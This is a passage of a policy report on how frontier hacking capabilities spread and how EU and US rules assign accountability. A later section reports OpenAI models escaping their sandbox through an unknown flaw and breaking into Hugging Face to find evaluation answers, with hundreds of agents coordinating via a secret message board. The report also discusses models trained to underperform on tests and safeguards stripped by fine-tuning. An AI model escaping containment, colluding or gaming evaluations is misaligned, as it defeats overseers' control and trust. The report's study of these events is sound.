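| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, and a review of the intended use | Fewer refusals on defensive work, but not with the newest models |
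| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger checks | Specialised hacking models, and fewer refusals from the newest general ones |

All these criteria concern who the applicants are and whether they might misuse the model. Members may test only systems they have permission to test, and they need separate approval to pass their access on to customers. A member could apparently follow all these rules without fixing any flaws.

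OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its vetting to prevent all misuse. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. If so, some people outside the programme had the capability during the head start meant for defenders, though the reports don't establish what they did with it.

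### How many flaws did defenders repair?

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired in total.

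More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows how many flaws its models found between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
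| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic can miss unannounced repairs and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an outside review may describe flaws that don't exist. In May the share was one in seven, but that figure covered only serious flaws.

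Reviewers are also a bottleneck. By May they had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated as serious. If they had reviewed no others by then, they have since reviewed about 28 a day. At that rate, they would need almost three years to review the candidates that nobody has yet reviewed or sent directly to a maintainer. They review serious flaws first, so the long wait is mainly for minor ones.

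Repairs are slow largely because many maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused its scheme for internet software in March because maintainers couldn't keep up, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). Some of the many reports describe flaws that an AI model made up, and maintainers have to read them to find that out.

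Companies that own their code can repair it much faster. In three weeks, businesses fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own software with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Repair therefore seems to depend more on having staff responsible for the code than on having the best model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, noticed in June that Anthropic's public record left out the only numbered flaw Anthropic had named when it announced the project.

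Anthropic has answered part of this criticism. The missing flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, is now on the list. For each flaw it hasn't yet described publicly, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Any change to the description would change the hash, so when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that Anthropic hasn't altered it. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

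OpenAI's figures are larger and harder to interpret. Its scanning tool had examined 30,000 codebases by June, and more than 500,000 of its findings had been "automatically determined to be fixed", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). That count comes from software checking its own findings, and it doesn't give a repair rate without the total number of findings. OpenAI also pays security researchers to bring finished repairs to open-source projects. Trail of Bits, which runs this work with OpenAI, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that maintainers had accepted 37 changes by 22 June. That is a small number, and it includes new tests and features as well as repairs, but finished repairs spare maintainers much of the work created by a report without a fix.

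Reports differ on whether the 948 Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit were all patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites one news outlet that said the owners had patched all of them, and another that said the project had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. A prepared patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and people install it. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

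### A timeline for one flaw

AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is about 122 to 213 days. In that time, a defender has to get access to the new model and find a flaw, the maintainer has to repair it, and users have to install the repair. The table adds up the time these steps take in a fast case and a slow one.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the defender | 2 days | 56 days |
| Find the flaw, check it and report it | 7 days | 30 days |
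| Write and release the repair | 14 days | 90 days |
| Install the repair | 45 days | 45 days |
| **Total** | **68 days** | **221 days** |
| Left over from a 4-month lag | 54 days | none (99 days late) |
| Left over from a 7-month lag | 145 days | none (8 days late) |

Anthropic currently aims to decide on applications to its lowest tier in two days, and the second group of Glasswing partners waited 56 days after the first. The times for finding and checking flaws are assumptions, because neither company publishes an average. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a repair is released if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

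In the fast case, installation takes two-thirds of the time. In the slow case, the repair takes longest, and even a seven-month lag isn't quite enough to finish. A new model speeds up finding the flaw most, but that step takes little time in either case. Early access to a better model therefore does little for a defender whose repairs take three months.

Both totals are probably too low for many flaws. An average repair time leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired yet. By 2 November, 209 days after Glasswing began, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known repair, though many of the reports came after April. The 45 days for installation is a customary allowance, and some machines will get the update much later or never. Anthropic warns that its count of repairs doesn't show how many people have installed them.

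Releasing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims that AI can turn such a comparison into a working exploit in 30 minutes, and that "the 90 day disclosure policy is dead" as a result. Some flaws will take longer, but GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox repairs into working exploits. Attackers who work from repairs don't need a model that can find unknown flaws, so much of the head start for installing repairs is already over.

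Keeping a flaw secret while maintainers prepare the repair is also getting harder. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found the same flaws independently, so an attacker might find them too. The coalition prepared protections with Cloudflare and others before it disclosed the flaws. Such protections can block attacks on a website until its owner installs the repair, which is the slowest step.

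Anthropic's test measures how much harm an attack could do, but the timeline suggests choosing who goes first by whether an organisation can repair the code and get the repair onto people's machines. A browser maker can do both within days, because browsers update themselves. A water utility may suffer more from an attack, but it usually can't change the software it bought. It therefore gains more if the software's maker gets early access and the utility gets help installing updates.

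### Why biology is different

Software defenders can find a flaw, repair it once, and copy the repair to a billion machines at almost no cost. If an AI model could help someone design a dangerous virus, giving the model to doctors first wouldn't let them repair people's immune systems in the same way.

Even a very fast response takes longer than the lag. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine came almost eleven months later. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to administer them. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were targeting. With a new AI capability, defenders would know only that more people might be able to make a virus, without knowing which one.

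Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which requires rules and software more than new science. Governments can also stockpile protective masks and monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses. But improving ventilation in public buildings, which would help against almost any airborne disease, takes years of construction. In *Cut Off*, an essay on who will get frontier AI, Leicht imagines defenders needing perhaps "another few weeks" for biological risks after dealing with hacking. That seems far too short, except for measures they have already prepared.

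In biology, a seven-month head start is therefore useful mainly for finishing work already under way, and governments would have to start most of that work before the capability appears.

### Containment or resilience?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for containment in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons and track their location. They also want developers to guard their model weights, and strong safeguards to keep the most dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They expect deterrence, rather than containment, to handle rival great powers.

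The best argument for restricting a new capability is that some attacks are much easier than the defence against them. A virus that one person releases can spread by itself, while defenders have to protect everyone. Infrastructure has a milder form of this problem, because power plants and water systems often run old software that operators can't stop to update, and its maker may have gone out of business. If everyone gets the same model, attackers can use it against these systems immediately, while defenders learn about flaws they can't repair. Governments can also loosen a restriction later, but they can't reverse a release.

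In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that containment will fail. Many people already know how to build capable models, and the cost of building them keeps falling. Containment works only if every capable developer in every country complies, and a single open release can end it. To make it last, governments would have to restrict open models and decide who may develop AI, which would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Everyone would also depend on a few models, so a weakness in one could affect a very large number of people at once.

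Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Writing a persuasive email, for example, is the same task for a charity and for a fraudster. An email filter can stop the fraud more easily because it can examine the sender and the links, and it works whichever model the fraudster used. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore invest in many overlapping defences, so that one can fail without causing a disaster.

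A Stimson Center essay makes a similar case about money and attention. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the cybersecurity agency CISA while Washington was tightening access to models. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview.

Events in 2026 exposed weaknesses in both containment and resilience. Containment gave defenders some months with Mythos Preview's abilities, but anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which comes close to them. Resilience improved slowly, even though wealthy companies paid for much of the work. Scanning the same software with each new model would provide better evidence. If each model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, defenders are reducing the number left to find, and wide access should eventually favour them. If each finds as many as before, defenders need a head start with every new model,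 and containment looks more valuable. It would also help to know whether losses from hacking rise after a strong open-weight release, and whether they rise mostly at organisations that were slow to update their software.

Containment and resilience conflict over open-weight models, because a government can't keep a capability from rogue actors if a developer publishes a model that has it. They also compete for political attention and, to some extent, for budgets. Otherwise they fit together fairly well, since containment provides time to build resilience.

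How much to restrict a capability should depend on how long defences take to build and how many people need it for legitimate work. The skills that help hackers also help millions of programmers, and defenders can fix many software flaws in a few months, so a short restriction followed by wide access seems reasonable. Very few people need help making viruses more infectious, and the defences take years, so a much longer restriction burdens society less and protects it more. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that containment can last, and their doubt applies to biology too, since export controls on chips have probably added only months of delay.

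### Who was left out

Anthropic alone decided who would get Mythos Preview first, and most of its choices were American. Leicht describes officials in allied capitals finding only a limited selection of US companies on the partner list. American institutions also got a warning that others didn't. Within days of the launch, senior US financial officials reportedly met the heads of major American banks to discuss the model. UN Today objects that Anthropic acted without a government mandate or any international oversight.

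The best reply is that protecting American software also protects foreigners. A hospital in Kenya that uses Windows or Linux benefits when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers repair a flaw, provided that it installs the update. Anthropic's open-source scans also found a serious flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. But these repairs don't protect software that a foreign bank or power company wrote for itself. Only someone with access to that code can scan it properly, so the owner needs either the model or a partner it trusts.

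Anthropic also widened the group with a second round covering more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. But the new partners began eight weeks after the first partners, which is nearly half of a four-month head start.

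A third defence of Anthropic's choice is that a small group was safer and quicker to set up. Every extra recipient adds a risk of leaks, and negotiations between governments over a fair list could have lasted longer than the head start. This is a better reason for keeping the list short in the first weeks than for keeping it American, since a company can vet a large European bank about as easily as an American one.

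Leicht expects the imbalance to last. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing power, so a developer can't serve everyone even if it wants to. US security agencies may also want to see a new model first, partly to exploit any flaws it reveals before anyone repairs them. The US government already reviews applications for Anthropic's most restricted tier, and it showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreigners altogether.

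He suggests that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would lose the energy and its investment. The guarantee wouldn't bind the US government, but companies with money at stake would have a reason to lobby it not to cut off access. Only countries with energy to spare can make such an offer, so it does little for the poorest countries.

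Small organisations face different limits on access, even in the United States. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI's rules partly support this complaint. Blue members get fewer refusals than other customers from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 models, and individuals can't apply for Red. Anthropic accepts small testing firms in its middle tier, but only if they have at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

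The companies have tried to reach smaller defenders through funding and intermediaries. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for open-source developers. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. It also lets security companies build its models into their products, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents as a way to reach more organisations. A small utility can benefit this way without passing OpenAI's checks itself, but the utility still depends on what its supplier offers and charges.

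Credits pay for more scanning, which is already the fastest step. A utility with two technicians would probably benefit more from a third person who can test and install updates. OpenAI's money also covers some help of this kind, including a pilot that trains staff at American public bodies and water systems and helps them coordinate repairs. The subsidies started in the United States, and in September OpenAI said it intended to extend them to partner countries in the following weeks.

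## Who answers for a capability at each stage of its spread under today's rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves who would get their best hacking models first, and no law made either company justify its choice. As of December 2026, European and American rules make the largest developers at least partly accountable for some of the other decisions that affect how a capability spreads, though the checks are often weak. The rules place almost no duties on the companies and people who get the capability later.

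### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Who it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for and reduce serious risks |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety documents and report incidents |
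| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026, not yet operating | Auditors that want a state credential | Show expertise in AI risk |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day, compulsory from 2029 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | Register and stay independent |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety documents and report incidents |
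| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Frontier developers | Similar to California's SB 53 |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six American companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor |

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider (a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risk. Providers of these models must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

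Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform the companies that build on their models, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption also requires an open licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence has such a condition, so the model probably wouldn't be exempt, whatever its training compute.

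The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also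 publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

California doesn't prescribe what the framework should contain. According to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state then holds developers to their own commitments, which gives them an incentive to promise little, because a vague framework contains less that the state can enforce than a detailed one.

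Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025), an American law firm. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face the penalty.

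California's two newer laws concern auditors. AB 1405 will require them to register, and bars them from checking their own earlier work. SB 813 lets them apply for a state credential as an "independent verification organization". Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The main incentive to hire one is that the audit is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from a model. Governor Gavin Newsom brought several deadlines forward in September, but the state still has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the credential. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register.

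New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, says all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in the White House Accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No Chinese developer signed it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The auditor could give a company's directors bad news they wouldn't otherwise hear, but the accord doesn't let anyone punish a company that ignores the auditor.

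### One capability, five holders

Suppose the capability is turning a newly published software fix into a working attack, which GLM-5.3 has already done with Firefox. The first developer trains its model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $20 billion a year and gives access only to vetted partners. A rival of similar size then offers the same capability in a public service. A third company, with revenue of $300 million, matches them with a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights online. A cloud company downloads the weights and runs the model for its customers. Finally, a user fine-tunes a copy until it no longer refuses anything.

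These companies are invented, but 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly the compute used to train the largest Chinese models. The table assumes that both laws apply to anyone who meets their definitions, wherever they are based, and that every developer offers its model in the EU.

| Holder | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents; the Commission can inspect and fine it | Publish a framework and a model report, report critical incidents, send quarterly summaries; the attorney general can seek penalties |
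| Rival with a public service | The same | The same |
| Open-weight developer | The same, because the open-source exemption doesn't apply | None |
| Hosting company | Usually none as a model provider | None |
| User who modifies the model | None, unless the modification is very large | None |

California's quarterly summaries cover models that only the developer's staff can use, whereas the EU's duties apply only once the provider puts the model on the European market. If the vetted partners were all American, the EU's Act might not apply to the model. But a model could also go unreported in California for a time. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks, a period that could fall between two summaries, and the state would then learn about such a model from news coverage before it received a summary.

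The risk of misuse rises sharply when the rival opens its service to the public. The EU's rules partly account for this, because a provider has to reduce the risks its own model creates and would need stronger safeguards for the public than for vetted partners. Under SB 53, the rival only has to follow its own framework, which may or may not require stronger safeguards.

The two laws differ most over the open-weight developer. Its model is at twice the EU's compute threshold, so the developer has to test it and reduce serious risks there. The model is at only a fifth of California's threshold, so SB 53 doesn't even require the developer to say whether it tested the model for hacking skills. The EU's powers are limited in practice, though. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model, but that won't delete the copies people have downloaded, and it is hard to collect a fine from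 a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

The hosting company didn't develop the model, so it usually isn't a provider under the EU Act. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so it doesn't cover the host either. Yet the host is the last company in the chain that can watch how people use the model and refuse to serve them.

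Under the EU guidelines, a user who modifies the model could become its new provider, but only by spending more than a third of the original training compute on the modification, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this case. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their own filtered models took about 1/1,800 of the original training compute, which is 1/600 of the threshold. The guidelines sensibly spare ordinary business users, but compute is a poor measure of a modification meant to remove safeguards.

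If the user breaks into someone's computer, ordinary criminal law applies whatever tool they used. The user may therefore face the harshest punishment of the five, but only after the harm has happened and only if the police can find them.

### Why later developers escape the thresholds

Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, explains that California combined its two thresholds to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models without burdening smaller companies. This works reasonably well for a new capability, because the biggest spender usually develops it first. But the capability then gets cheaper to build while the thresholds stay the same.

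The formula for a follower's wait also gives the time, in years, until a capability that first took C FLOP to train can be matched with less than a threshold T:

t = ln(C / T) / ln g

For the first developer's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the different estimates of g give these times:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until it falls below California's 10²⁶ | Until it falls below the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 37 months |
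| 6× | 7 months | 23 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 18 months |
| 16× | 5 months | 15 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, California's threshold stops covering efficient followers after about six months, which is within AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. The EU's threshold covers them for a year longer. Distillation can shorten both periods, because neither law clearly counts the compute that another company spent training the teacher model. California does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by splitting its training into stages.

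If the first developer distils its model's hacking skills into a small model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that model also falls below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, and the developer doesn't have to publish a report on it.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. To keep up with a tenfold fall each year, California would have to lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP within three years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than that, so the law would cover many companies and mostly harmless models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold, on the other hand, continues to cover older, inefficient models that are no longer especially capable. The California Department of Technology has to recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

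The revenue threshold has similar problems. It depends on the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would count as small until January 2028. Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people have the capability, since a company that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that millions of people use. But removing the revenue test wouldn't bring the open-weight developer in this case under SB 53, because its model falls below the compute threshold.

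### Measuring the capability instead

A law could instead apply to any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, however little it cost to train. In the five-holder case, all three developers would then have the same duties. The European Commission can already do something like this, since it can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

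The Act, however, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the frontier keeps moving, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview may stop meeting this definition while hospitals still run software it can break into. A threshold based on a fixed level of danger, like OpenAI's "High" threshold, would avoid this problem.

Compute is much easier to measure, though. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but can test for a capability only once the model exists. Running the test can be fairly cheap. Ten attempts at AISI's network attack cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. The larger expense is paying experts to design a realistic test and get the best out of the model, and they would have to repeat this work as attack methods improved. Testing every fine-tuned version on Hugging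 Face would be impractical.

The result of a small test also depends partly on chance. Suppose the law covers any model that completes a simulated attack at least once in ten runs. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of failing all ten runs and falling outside the law. If its developer could take the test three times and submit the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 29%. More runs would reduce the error, and an independent tester could stop developers from picking the lowest score, but both add to the cost.

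Developers would have other ways to get a low score. A model that refuses the test would appear harmless, even though someone could later remove the refusals. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Opus 4.7 because of refusals. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the known questions without removing the skill, or choose poor settings for the test. The tester would therefore need the weights, or at least a version without safeguards, plus some questions the developer hadn't seen.

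Even a test done honestly can underestimate what a model will be able to do, because people improve models after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Users can let a model compute for longer. One technique of this kind helped a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Users can also build better software around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a zero-day vulnerability. In the five-holder case, the open-weight model might pass a test at release and become dangerous only when the host gives it more computing power or a user gives it better tools.

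Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should keep the rules for models and add rules for developers as organisations, for the systems people build on models, and for cloud providers. Most of the group works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved from developers to other companies. But their examples are still a problem for both compute thresholds and capability tests, which measure the model before anyone has improved it.

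Neither kind of threshold is enough by itself. Compute works well as an early warning that a company may be about to train a dangerous model, but a capability test is better for deciding what the company must do before release, particularly if it plans to publish the weights.

### What SB 53 has revealed so far

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, explains the thinking behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws. They also say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough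 information about serious incidents.

Some of the people who worked on the study have since joined organisations that the law affects. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

ARI, which wants stronger federal rules, is more doubtful about verification. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two views are compatible, because the state can investigate a particular claim but nobody has to check the claims routinely.

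Outsiders can see whether a company has published its framework and model reports, and can compare the two, but they mostly can't check whether the tests took place as described. The public sees even less of what goes to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the quarterly summaries to staff who need them, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. There will be no official public count of incidents until 2027, when the office starts publishing anonymised figures once a year.

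The first big test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking evaluation that OpenAI was running internally. The models were taking the evaluation with their safety filters switched off, and they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own evaluation.

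OpenAI is far above both of California's thresholds, but it didn't have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 mainly requires developers to report incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

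Under the same definition, a developer has to report a theft of model weights as such only if it results in death or injury, so it could lose a dangerous model to a foreign agency without having to tell California. Europe's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter and asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

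SB 53 didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, so what the public learned depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Mission Local reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that found a secret message board joined the attack. That is valuable evidence about the models, but it provides little evidence about whether the company had been careless.

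There has been little enforcement. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and no penalties under the law appear to have been announced since. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for its agents' attacks. If Bonta wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models, but a ruling on the attacks wouldn't by itself show whether companies' safety reports are accurate.

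OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill vetoed by Newsom in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A state report in November went further, proposing a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents and compulsory testing by licensed auditors, who would give regulators their unredacted findings. It also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. A METR employee had told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

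The proposals aren't binding and need new legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They also might not cover the open-weight developer in the worked case. UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models, although Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, refers to standards for all AI companies. The report's proposals would also let officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, but that power wouldn't cover downloaded copies.

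### An industry division of duties

The laws largely leave out hosting companies, but an industry scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), includes them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, approved it in May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the supply of the model, and describes eight roles. Its central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

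In the framework's example, an attacker tricks a business's chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model's developer is accountable for documenting how easily such tricks work on the model, and the cloud provider for keeping its customers' systems separate. The company that built the chatbot should have limited which data the chatbot could reach. The business that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared for an incident. Without such a division, each company can blame another, and nobody fixes the problem.

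The scheme fills some gaps in the five-holder case. The host has to control access, check what users send and monitor what the model produces. Someone who significantly modifies a model and distributes it takes on the role of model provider, however little compute the modification took. This provision is better suited than the EU's one-third rule to cases where someone strips a model's safeguards.

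But CoSAI can't inspect or fine a host, and the framework describes its controls as illustrations, "not requirements". Making one party accountable also works badly when that party is hiding. Under the framework, a user who removes a model's refusals and distributes the result is accountable for the new version, but may be the only person in the chain whom nobody can identify.

One of the framework's examples shows why an enforcer matters. An airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline refused to honour it. A Canadian court ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The amount was small, but the airline had to explain itself to someone who could reject the explanation and make it pay.

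Contracts can provide some of this enforcement between businesses. A bank could write CoSAI's duties into its agreement with a hosting company and sue if the host failed to monitor the model. A hospital attacked by the host's other customers would have no such agreement. It would have to rely on general liability law, and it would need to find out which model the attackers had used before it could sue the host or the developer.

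## What would a framework shared by rival companies and states need?

A contract or a national law binds only some of the companies that will soon have a frontier capability, so others can supply what the bound companies withhold. A shared framework would have to cover rivals who distrust one another, including some who profit by staying outside it.

| Requirement | What it would contain | What fails without it |
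|---|---|---|
| A common measure of capability and lag | The same tests, run the same way, with dates counted from first internal use | Rivals argue about whether a model is dangerous until it is already out |
| Duties set by capability | A fixed danger level that applies however the developer reached it | Cheap, distilled and modified models escape the rules |
| Notice before weights go public | Test results and a planned date, sent weeks ahead | Defenders and attackers get the model on the same day |
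| Shared incident reports | An agreed trigger, a deadline and a list of recipients | Companies repeat one another's accidents |
| Independent checks | Evaluators who see the weights and records and can report freely | Everyone has to take the developer's word |
| A reason for latecomers to join | Benefits that outsiders don't get | Outsiders win the customers that members turn away |
| Consequences for breach | Losses larger than the gain from cheating | Companies comply only when it costs them little |

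### Deciding which models count

The common measure has to come first because the other rules depend on it. In late 2026 a Chinese official could truthfully say that Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind on a general index, and an American official could reply that open-weight models were six to seven months behind at hacking. To settle this dispute, both sides would need to test the models without safeguards, using the same tasks, tools and number of tokens. Each side could keep some questions secret and publish a hash of them beforehand, so that the other could detect if it later swapped in easier ones.

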